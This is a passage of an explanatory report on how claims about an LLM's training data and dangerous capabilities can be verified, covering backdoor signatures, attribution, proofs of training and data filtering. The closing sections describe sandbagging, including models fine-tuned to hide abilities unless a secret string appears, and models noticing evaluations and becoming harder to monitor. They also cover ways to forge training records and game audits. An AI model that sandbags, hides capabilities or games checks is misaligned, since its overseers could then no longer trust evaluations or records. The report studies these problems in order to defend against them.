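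*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes vTune, a related method for checking whether a company paid to fine-tune a model has done the work. vTune adds a trigger phrase to the prompts of about 0.5% of the training examples and an improbable "signature" to the start of their replies. After training, the customer sends about ten prompts with the trigger and looks for the signature. In tests on seven datasets, the probability of passing by luck was mostly around 10⁻⁴⁰. Every trigger also produced its signature when the fine-tuning was done through OpenAI's service.

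The medical vendor could use vTune to give hospitals excellent evidence that its model trained on the licensed articles, which they never doubted. The hospitals want to know whether the answers depend on anything else, and vTune can't show that, because the model would produce the signatures just as reliably if its base had trained on the entire web. A failed test also does not prove that the company left the data out, according to the vTune paper.

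Marks are more useful to a firm that fine-tunes models for competing banks. The firm could put different marks in each bank's files and test every model for every mark. If Bank B's model completed one of Bank A's marks, the firm would have broken its promise to keep the files apart.

### Does a negative result show non-use?

Most of this research aims to catch developers who used a text. A developer defending an isolation claim needs the reverse, evidence that it did not. How much a negative result provides depends on how often the test would have caught real use. If use and non-use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of use after a negative result is

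(1 − detection rate) / [(1 − detection rate) + (1 − false-positive rate)]

The table applies this formula to results from Banaei and colleagues and from the ICML marks.

| What the verifier tested | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Probability of use after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document with one exposure, ideal reference | 3.8% | 1% | 49.3% |
| A scientific paper with eight exposures, ideal reference | 79% | 1% | 17.5% |
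| A marked collection used for fine-tuning | 96.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

A negative result for a single document is almost no evidence that the model excluded the restricted data. A negative result could meaningfully support the claim made by the banks' firm if the firm first showed that its test would detect the marks under its own training conditions. The test would still miss facts that reached the model in reworded form.

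Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, try to show non-use directly for collections without marks. Their test, PRISM, starts with a reference model that certainly did not train on the collection, for example because it is older. The verifier makes a second version of the reference by fine-tuning it on the collection while also training it to imitate the target model. All three models then rank the documents by difficulty. If the target did not train on the collection, its ranking should agree better with the untouched reference:

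Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(fine-tuned reference, target)

Here ρ is the correlation between two rankings. PRISM clears the target if Δ is reliably above zero.

In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four Pythia models of training on any of the eight collections tested, and did not clear a fifth model that had trained on them. An older test designed to detect use missed three of the five collections the researchers tried it on, so treating its negative results as clearance would have been a mistake.

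PRISM can also clear a model of using data that it did train on. With a reference of 160 million weights, it wrongly cleared the fifth model of three out of four collections that the model had trained on, and an even smaller reference made the same three errors. The test's p-value measures only whether Δ is really positive, and with a weak reference, a positive Δ apparently doesn't mean that the model didn't use the data. A developer could exploit this by choosing the reference that gives the result it wants.

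PRISM also needs a specific collection that the developer used either completely or not at all. A publisher could supply its archive, for example, and the result could help a developer that had excluded the archive support its claim. PRISM can't test whether a vendor used only its licensed articles in this way, because nobody can supply a collection of everything else.

### Tools that trace answers to training text

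The vendor might instead offer a tool that shows the training documents behind each answer. If the tool searches only the licensed articles, it will show only licensed articles, regardless of what the model learned from the web. A useful tool would also have to search the pretraining data.

Data attribution results are estimates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to check them. One is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the attribution scores predict how the outputs change. The other is to plant or identify documents that support a fact and see whether they rank near the top.

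Attribution can work well when only a few documents matter. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports an experiment in which some training examples contained planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the errors less often when the ranking came from an attribution method than when it came from a simpler method. Attribution is harder for facts that appear on thousands of web pages.

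Retraining a large model for each check takes too much compute, so researchers often use substitutes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly measures how far the top-ranked documents can raise the probability of an answer, though it also checks this measure against full retraining. Testing an isolation claim requires measuring the effect of leaving documents out. The two effects can differ because a document may strengthen an answer that the model would have given anyway.

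Recent papers give further reasons to be cautious about influence scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed documents or changed their weight in training. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring documents had the property that mattered. A document may score highly for an answer about insulin because it has the same format as the answer, even if it doesn't contain the relevant fact.

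Different methods can also rank different documents first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and pick the one that supports a desired claim. A verifier should therefore choose the method before seeing any scores. The scores are most useful for finding documents to investigate. If an excluded web page ranks highly for an answer, the verifier can read the page, check whether the licensed articles contain the same fact, and ask the model about other details that appear only on that page.

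## Proving what went into a training run

A developer accused of using excluded data can give a verifier the record of its training run to check. If the record describes the real run, checking it would settle many questions that tests on the finished model cannot. But a developer may be able to write a convincing record of a run that never took place.

### Forging a record

The forging argument made by Thudi and colleagues depends on how a single training update works. The program averages the gradients of all the documents in a batch and moves the weights by that average:

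θ_next = θ − (η / b) · sum over z in batch of ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here b is the number of documents in the batch and η is the step size. Only the average gradient affects the weights. If a model had a single weight, two documents with gradients of 3 and 5 would move it as far as two with gradients of 1 and 7. A real model has too many weights for an exact match to be likely, but a developer can search for a close one. In the attack, the developer draws many candidate batches from documents it is willing to admit to, computes the average gradient of each, and keeps the batch whose average is closest to the original's. Doing this for every batch that contained an excluded document produces a record with the same saved weights and no excluded documents.

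An auditor cannot tell from a model's weights which documents the developer used, so Thudi and colleagues conclude that when a developer says it has removed someone's data, an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forged training records as a defence against membership inference. Suppose a publisher's test indicates that a model was trained on one of the publisher's articles. The developer responds with a forged record that leaves the article out, and a third party confirms the record by rerunning its steps. Kong and colleagues call this a proof of repudiation. It shows only that the developer could have reached nearly the same model without the article, but that may be enough to raise a reasonable doubt.

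Reusing forged batches for many examples made the method about a thousand times faster. It produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The method failed on outliers because no other images produced similar gradients. A canary is an outlier by design, so a publisher's claim would probably be harder to refute if it relied on a long random number hidden in the article than if it relied on the article's ordinary prose.

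### How close a forgery comes

Even an honest record rarely reproduces exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the software that runs graphics chips often picks the order by timing a few options first. A verifier who reruns a step therefore accepts it if

‖θ_recorded − θ_recomputed‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. A forgery passes if its error is also below ε.

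The first papers on forging did not compare the errors in forgeries with honest errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both, using models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. When the attacker had to replace every example in a batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a coarser format. When the attacker had to replace only one example, the results varied widely. The closest forgeries, in bfloat16 with batches of 100, had errors between one and ten times as large as honest ones.

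Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier would catch the existing attacks. This is reassuring for models of that size, but developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16, the format in which forgeries came closest to succeeding. The tolerance, ε, is also hard to choose. With one small model, rerunning a step on the same chip gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, so a verifier might set ε at that level. An honest record made on a different chip could differ by up to 10⁻⁶, and the verifier would reject it. Other researchers want ε to be zero, which works if the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds.

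Forging therefore threatens some claims more than others. A developer that wants to hide its use of one article has the easier case, because it only has to replace one document in a handful of batches. The medical vendor would have to replace nearly every document in nearly every batch to pretend that its base model was trained on licensed text, and forgeries of that kind were the easiest to detect.

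### Five kinds of training evidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a training record more trustworthy. The table lists five, roughly in order of increasing strength and resources required.

| Evidence | What the verifier sees | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Hashes of the data and code, with a date and signature | That the developer trained on the listed files and nothing else |
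| Proof-of-learning | The data, the settings and a series of saved weights | The starting weights, and that no forgery fits within the tolerance |
| Proof of training data | The data and saved weights, with fewer steps to rerun | That unlisted data would leave a detectable trace |
| Trusted hardware | A report signed by the chip | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A short proof, with hashes of the data, program and starting weights | Standard cryptographic assumptions, and the starting weights |

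A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. To make a signed record, the developer hashes its training code and every training document, combines the hashes into one, and signs and dates the result. This takes almost no time or money and already goes beyond what the certificates and disclosure rules require. A verifier can then confirm that nobody has altered the list of documents and code since the developer signed it, but not that the list is complete.

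Forging happens after training, so it matters when the developer commits to the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) have the developer publish a hash of the dataset before training begins. In one version, the developer also shares a random seed that determines which documents go into each batch. This prevents the developer from choosing batches afterwards based on the gradients they produce.

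Proof-of-learning adds saved copies of the weights. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to prove who had trained a model. The verifier loads one copy, trains it on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the next copy. At two bytes per weight, each copy of the medical vendor's 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes. The verifier also needs the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that most training programs use to set the size of each update. Suliman and colleagues point out that a valid record establishes which data produced a model only if the starting weights were random, and the medical vendor started from a finished base model.

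In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation, called proof of training data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, explain that it relies on a language model's tendency to overfit briefly to the data it has just trained on. A copy of the weights should therefore predict the most recent batches unusually well, and a verifier can test this without rerunning the training. If the record lists documents that the developer never used, those documents won't show the effect. But if the developer also trained on documents that it left off the list, the listed ones can still show it. The check therefore often misses undeclared additions, which are the main concern with an isolation claim.

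Trusted hardware is a chip with a sealed area that hashes the program it loads and signs a report using a key from the manufacturer. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) notes that such chips are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and that everyone has to trust a central party. The signed report's value also depends on how much of the training happens inside the sealed area. In one configuration, Akgül and colleagues put inside the sealed area only the software that selects the documents and manages the run, and left the gradients outside. They argue that hardware alone cannot settle which data a developer used. A system that did all its training inside the sealed area and hashed every batch would come closer to settling it.

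A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer translates each training step into equations, then proves that it knows documents and intermediate values that satisfy them. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer or a chipmaker, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of a small modern language model. They also cite a 2026 design by Pierre Peigné and colleagues for proving frontier training runs, which is still a formal sketch and relies on dedicated hardware.

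### Replaying a random sample of steps

A verifier with the full record can save money by rerunning only some of the steps. Suppose that k steps in the record are false, that the verifier replays each step independently with probability p, and that replaying a false step always exposes it. The probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the verifier has a 1% chance of catching a single false step. The chance of catching at least one rises to 50% if there are 69 false steps, 95% if there are 299 and 99% if there are 459. The developer must not know in advance which steps the verifier will choose, or it could cheat on the others.

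Sampling makes little sense for the medical vendor's fine-tuning run. The run has about 500 steps, so a 1% sample would include about five and would almost certainly miss a single false step. Rerunning all 500 would take one chip less than two hours.

For the pretraining run, sampling is much more useful. Replaying 1% of it would take a single chip about seven months, or a hundred chips about two days. But the chance of detection depends on the number of false steps, and each pretraining step covers a lot of text. If a step covered 4 million tokens, 68 false steps could contain 272 million tokens of excluded text, more than five times the vendor's licensed collection, and a 1% sample would miss all of them about half the time. A small sample can therefore support a claim that excluded text made up very little of the training data, but not a claim that there was none, because catching a single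 false step 95% of the time requires replaying 95% of the run.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma published a system that makes random replay cheap enough to use throughout training. It works alongside the training program and adds to a signed record at every step:

1. Before the update, it records hashes of the batch and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state.
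2. After the update, it records new fingerprints. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, and the system uses each signing key only once, so nobody can quietly rewrite an earlier entry.
3. It computes a random number from the record so far, including both sets of fingerprints. This number decides whether to check the step, so the trainer has already committed to a result before finding out.
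4. If the number selects the step, a sealed copy of the update program repeats it from the same starting point, and the system compares the results.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, so for each matrix θ the system hashes θQ, where Q is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than θ. If Q has l columns, anyone who changes a row of θ without changing the fingerprint must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. During a check, the system also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly. This comparison is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

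Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. When the largest model was split across two graphics chips and 1% of steps were checked, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can check the finished record on one processor core, using a fixed amount of memory however long the record is. The system was nearly certain to detect data that the researchers had secretly substituted, added or removed, at the amounts that other research suggests are enough to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method was much less reliable at detecting additions.

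The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. Training on an undeclared batch normally changes the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and each check compares that state in full, so the simple replay formula is a fair guide. A more careful cheat could leave the state correct and hide a change to the weights where the fingerprint cannot register it. Liu and Sharma's proof then guarantees only that the system catches each false step with probability of at least about

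p · g / N

where g is the smallest number of weights such a change must alter and N is the total number. If p is 1%, g is 100 and N is 2 billion, this comes to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is no protection at all. The practical case rests on an experiment in which the researchers tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's behaviour on chosen text while evading the fingerprint. Rounding errors in the weights apparently helped to expose the changes, and the fingerprint detected every altered model in their results.

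The system can check whether the developer trained on a given passage (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). The record contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in the training data, where L is a length fixed in advance. Someone who has the passage hashes it in the same way and looks for a match. If the developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can use these queries to find out whether the developer trained on something it shouldn't have, such as the questions in a public test. Confirming the rest of the data requires access to that data.

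A match requires identical tokens, so a paraphrase of an excluded article would pass an exclusion query. To check an isolation claim more reliably, a verifier with a copy of the approved data could hash all of it and look for entries in the record that match none of it. A paraphrase would appear as unidentified text, even if nobody knew its source. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard already does something similar by comparing each run with a library of known corpora and showing how much of the run's text it can identify.

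The greatest weakness is that the replays run on the trainer's own computer, and the verifier only reads the resulting record. To stop the trainer from faking the record, the system includes a deliberately scrambled program that holds the signing keys and measures the rest of the software. Liu and Sharma make what they describe as an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or modify this program. A cryptographic virtual machine could replace the scrambled program but would run more slowly.

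They have not commissioned a full professional security audit, but they gave an AI agent running Kimi K3 the software and eight hours to produce a false record that would pass verification. The agent failed. This is only mild evidence that the software is secure, because a developer trying to win a lawsuit could spend far longer and use a stronger agent.

### The unexamined base model

Training Witnesses makes no claim about where the starting weights came from. Liu and Sharma chose this so that the system would also work for fine-tuning, and they assume that the verifier has the starting weights and can inspect them. But the verifier cannot determine from those weights which documents they were trained on.

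The zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning that Akgül and colleagues published in October 2025 have the same gap. Their system takes three public inputs: a hash of the starting weights θ₀, a description of the training program, and a hash of the dataset D. It then proves that

θ_(t+1) = Update(θ_t, batch_t) for every step t, with every document in batch_t taken from D

and that the last set of weights is the released model. Because the system works in rounded arithmetic, each equation has to hold only within a stated margin. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that a loose margin weakens the guarantee.

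The proof can also show that the data followed certain rules. For example, a developer could prove that each pass used no more than a certain number of examples from a sensitive category, without revealing which ones.

For a LoRA adapter, the proof covers how the developer trained B and A, and confirms that the base weights W did not change. In the earlier example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it would account for the 131,000 numbers in the adapter but not for the origin of the 16.8 million in W. The medical vendor could prove that it fine-tuned only on the licensed articles, and its model could still name the winner of an old football tournament from the base model's training.

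Such a proof would probably be practical for the vendor. Akgül and colleagues report between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds per training step, or between 2 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes for 500 steps. The proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in under a fifth of a second. The rounding raises perplexity by 2% to 3%. The proving times are surprisingly short, given that Namazi and colleagues list 620 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves only that a language model produced a given answer. The fine-tuning figures may therefore be for a much smaller model than the vendor's.

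These proofs suit the firm that fine-tunes models for competing banks much better. The firm promises only that each bank's model does not draw on the other banks' files, and if the base model is older than those files, the starting weights cannot depend on them. A proof that Bank B's adapter trained only on a particular dataset would then be enough, as long as someone Bank A trusts has checked that the dataset contains none of Bank A's files, which the hash alone would not show.

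The medical vendor would need a second proof, from the company that pretrained the base model. If that company had recorded its own run from random weights, and the hash of its final weights matched the hash of θ₀ in the vendor's proof, the two proofs would form one continuous record. Nobody has produced such a record for a model of 8 billion weights with either of these systems. The record would confirm that the base model trained on 15 trillion tokens of mostly web text, so the vendor would do better to start with a base model trained on cleaner data.

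### What ZKPROV proves

ZKPROV appears to offer what the medical vendor wants. It attaches a proof to each answer, which Namazi and colleagues say lets users verify that the answer came from a model trained on approved data. In their example, a doctor asks about survival among a hospital's breast cancer patients, and the answer must come from the hospital's approved records, not from public or outside sources. They tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions and answers.

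An authority, such as the hospital, first signs a description of each approved dataset that includes a hash of its contents. The model provider fine-tunes the base weights W₀ to get W and computes the change in each layer j, ΔW_j = W_j − W₀,j. It then uses the signed description and some secret random values to generate a vector v_j for each layer, and calculates

B_j = ⟨ΔW_j, v_j⟩

which means multiplying the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. The zero-knowledge proof establishes four things:

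- The authority signed the dataset's description.
- Each B_j is the correct product of ΔW_j and v_j.
- Each ΔW_j is the difference between the provider's weights and the base weights.
- A final hash combines the dataset's description with this particular prompt and answer.

None of these four facts involves training. Suppose the provider obtains a valid signature for the licensed articles but fine-tunes the model on patients' forum posts. It can still compute ΔW_j from the forum-trained model, multiply it by v_j, and prove that the multiplication is correct. If v_j is (3, 4), a ΔW_j of (2, −1) gives a B_j of 2, and a ΔW_j of (0, 5) from different training data gives a B_j of 20. The provider could prove either result correct, and could do the same if ΔW_j were random numbers.

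The formal security proof does not close this gap. It defines a successful forgery as a valid proof that contains a signature on a description the authority never signed. The security proof therefore rules out a provider inventing a dataset, but not attaching a genuine signature to a model trained on something else. Namazi and colleagues say elsewhere that a valid proof implies that the approved data influenced the model, but none of the steps they prove would establish this. The final hash also doesn't show that the model wrote the answer, because the provider can hash any text.

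Leaving out the training steps makes the system fast. Namazi and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 32 layers, although a comparison later in the paper gives 122 seconds. They suggest combining ZKPROV with separate proofs of training and of the model's answers. This combination could supply the missing link between dataset and weights, but most of the assurance would then come from the proof of training. In the biomedical experiment, that proof would also have to cover Llama's pretraining to show that an answer did not draw on public sources.

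### When the developer has seen the audit

Even a sound proof of training can certify a bad model if the developer chose the data with the audit in mind. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model, and reported that six were at least partly vulnerable to deliberately constructed training data. Three of the six are vulnerable as described, and the other three would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, as the schemes' designers envisage.

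One example is an insurance company that saves money by rejecting claims. An auditor wants proof that the company's model is accurate, but the company has already seen the audit cases. The company builds a training set from those cases with their correct answers, then surrounds each one with almost identical cases marked "reject". A decision tree trained on this data gets the audit cases right and rejects nearly everything else. In one experiment, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new cases from the same population.

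The company trained the model on the data it declared, so a zero-knowledge proof of training would be valid. Statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data don't reliably help either, because the company can add more copies of the audit cases until the two datasets look alike.

A developer can carry out the attack on privacy certificates without seeing any audit data. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so the developer can weaken a person's protection by including that person's record many times. The training program adds the required noise and the certificate is valid, but it greatly overstates that person's protection.

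The remedy for accuracy and fairness audits is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases, independently of the model and its training data. An auditor who reveals the cases during an audit needs new ones for the next audit.

None of the nine schemes certifies where training data came from, but the same rule applies to tests for leakage. If a hospital always used the same published list of football questions, the medical vendor could train its model to get them wrong. The hospital should write its questions after the vendor has committed to a hash of the weights, then check that the vendor deploys those weights.

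### What the file's hash leaves out

A hash depends only on a file's contents, so a textbook chapter has the same hash whether its publisher licensed it or a stranger uploaded it with a false licence. Akgül and colleagues store a licence identifier with each example and include it in the hash. Their system can therefore prove that every example carried an acceptable label, but someone still has to check whether the label is true. ZKPROV leaves this to the signing authority, which it assumes to be honest. The signature identifies who vouched for the file, which may help a hospital or a court decide whom to hold responsible.

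A hash also can't show whether a nurse or a chatbot wrote a patient leaflet. A developer could attach a signed statement to each generated document naming the model that wrote it, but a dishonest developer could leave the statement off. An honest developer would also need a training record for that model, and for any model that wrote part of that model's training data.

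## Evidence for claims about dangerous capabilities

A government worried about biological weapons wants to know whether anyone can get a model to help make one. A complete training record would establish which documents the model learned from, but concluding from the record that the model can't help make a weapon requires separate evidence. Developers sometimes draw that conclusion on the grounds that the model never learned from the relevant papers.

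### Two claims that come apart

A model can help with material it never trained on. If a user pastes a virology paper written after training ended into the prompt, a capable model can still explain it. Training on material also doesn't guarantee that a model learns much from it. TimeCapsuleLLM, for example, recalled almost nothing about the period its training texts came from. A similarly weak model trained on every virology paper would probably be no use to anyone planning an attack.

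The two claims also have different logical forms. The data claim concerns a finite list of documents, which a verifier can in principle check to the end. The capability claim concerns everything that a user might try:

max over methods a costing at most b of Pr[a succeeds at task T with model M] ≤ τ

Here b is the user's budget of money, time, skill and data, and τ is the highest success rate that the developer considers acceptable. A capability claim can't be checked unless it states T, b and τ. If a tester tries ten methods, the best success rate among them is only a lower bound on the maximum.

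### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public evidence that leaving data out limits a capability is in *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each. They aimed to limit the knowledge tested by the biology questions in WMDP, which relates to biological weapons but is fairly harmless in itself.

The filter flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. It flagged about 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the strong version deleted them all. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed there from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing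 used for training.

The researchers first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they scored each answer separately by the probability a model gave to its text, then compared the scores. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and had no apparent loss of general knowledge outside biology.

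The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the target subjects. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the target subjects. This second result may be more useful to a developer that expects customers to adapt its model.

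The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the computing required would not stop a determined user. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text to train on would be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That sum also paid for writing the questions, so an attacker would probably spend less collecting papers that are already published. The researchers built the term list from the same documents they used in the attack, so their results are evidence about subjects that the filter's designers had thought of.

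The filter did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering may also work better for some capabilities than others. In earlier studies, removing toxic text from training data did not consistently make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. If that is right, filtering would better support a claim about a rare laboratory technique than one about hacking, much of which is ordinary programming skill.

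Anthropic published a more modest result in August 2025. Its researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. This reduced the models' lead over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without significant harm to other abilities. A model that had scored 34% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, would fall to about 31%. The filters and the questions both differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is hard to say why the effect was smaller, but a developer can't assume that every reasonable filter will bring a model down to chance.

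### Suppression during pretraining

After removing documents, a developer can also train the model against them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on models of up to about a billion weights, using general medical text as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content and removed the top 20% by volume. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

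Each model was fine-tuned on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the number of tokens this took, which is the measure of resistance.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
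| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The trend is striking, but the researchers pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. Suppression barely affected general performance. It reduced performance in biology, the nearest subject the model was supposed to keep, somewhat more than filtering alone did.

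The protection is weak in absolute terms, because the 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of what the largest model trained on and would fit in perhaps a few hundred full-length papers. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this, and they add that their results may not extend to larger models or to knowledge that is actually hazardous. Medicine is a broad subject that appears across the web, so a narrow technical field could be easier or harder to suppress.

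In Glarou and Jaggi's study, 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning were enough to overcome filtering alone, while the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could pick out correct facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve just from learning how such papers are worded and laid out. Their unfiltered model was also small, so its performance was easy to match. A statement that a model "resists" a given amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without the measure of recovery.

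Suppression also separates the two claims. As with unlearning, the model was trained on the excluded documents, so the developer could no longer say that it never learned from them. Yet this model is harder to make dangerously capable than one that never learned from them.

### What a model can infer or look up

Removing the documents that state a fact may leave others that imply it. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could afterwards say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. In other experiments, models worked out the rule behind a function from separate examples of its inputs and outputs. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

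Later work by Balesni, Korbak and Evans found a limit. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, then asked questions that required both facts. The models could combine the facts if they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. This is only partly reassuring, because most current models do write out their reasoning, and they may need to do so less often than the models tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of recent British government tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Those problems were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model can combine facts from separate training documents, but it does suggest that a limit measured on models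 from 2024 may not hold for long.

A filter can't fully solve this problem, because hazardous conclusions may follow from premises that are needed for ordinary science. Deleting those premises too would remove much of biology, and nobody has a list of every hazardous combination of them.

Models trained on genetic sequences instead of text provide a more direct warning. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences that were in neither the original training data nor the new set. In another study that year, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Simple probes also found relevant information in models that had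 not been fine-tuned, probably because the excluded genomes have a lot in common with those in the training data. These tests measured prediction and did not show that the models could design anything dangerous. But many of the excluded sequences are in public databases, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that might slow one in the case *Deep Ignorance* studied.

Search tools can also give a model information that its training data left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for hazardous information could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about looking up a single fact, but it is weaker when the hard part is understanding ten papers and noticing where they disagree, a task people use these models for. The relevant measure is how much more a person achieves with the documents and the model than with the documents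 alone.

The same property can be useful when a developer keeps control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research that only trusted users can access. A vaccine laboratory would then have the model's full capabilities, even though its weights contain little of that research.

### Why a low score may mislead

Testers usually establish that a capability is missing by trying to get the model to show it. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that decisions about release treat a low score as evidence of absence. This fails if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. If a model can do a task with probability c, and holds back with probability s when tested, then

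observed success rate = c × (1 − s)

A model that can do the task 60% of the time but holds back in 95% of tests (sandbagging) will score 3%. Asking more questions will only give a more precise estimate of that 3%. The earlier calculation about a thousand clean answers assumed that the model behaves the same way for the tester and the user, which isn't true of a model that sandbags.

A dishonest developer could produce such a model on purpose. One known method is to fine-tune a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret string, and a small adapter is enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared sets of five models, some trained to underperform on certain tests and others harmless decoys, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart. Prompting often failed to bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on even a single correct demonstration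 worked consistently. However, this fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

It is less clear how often models deliberately underperform without being trained or told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says that by late 2025 AISI had found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and models have since become better at noticing tests.

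AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

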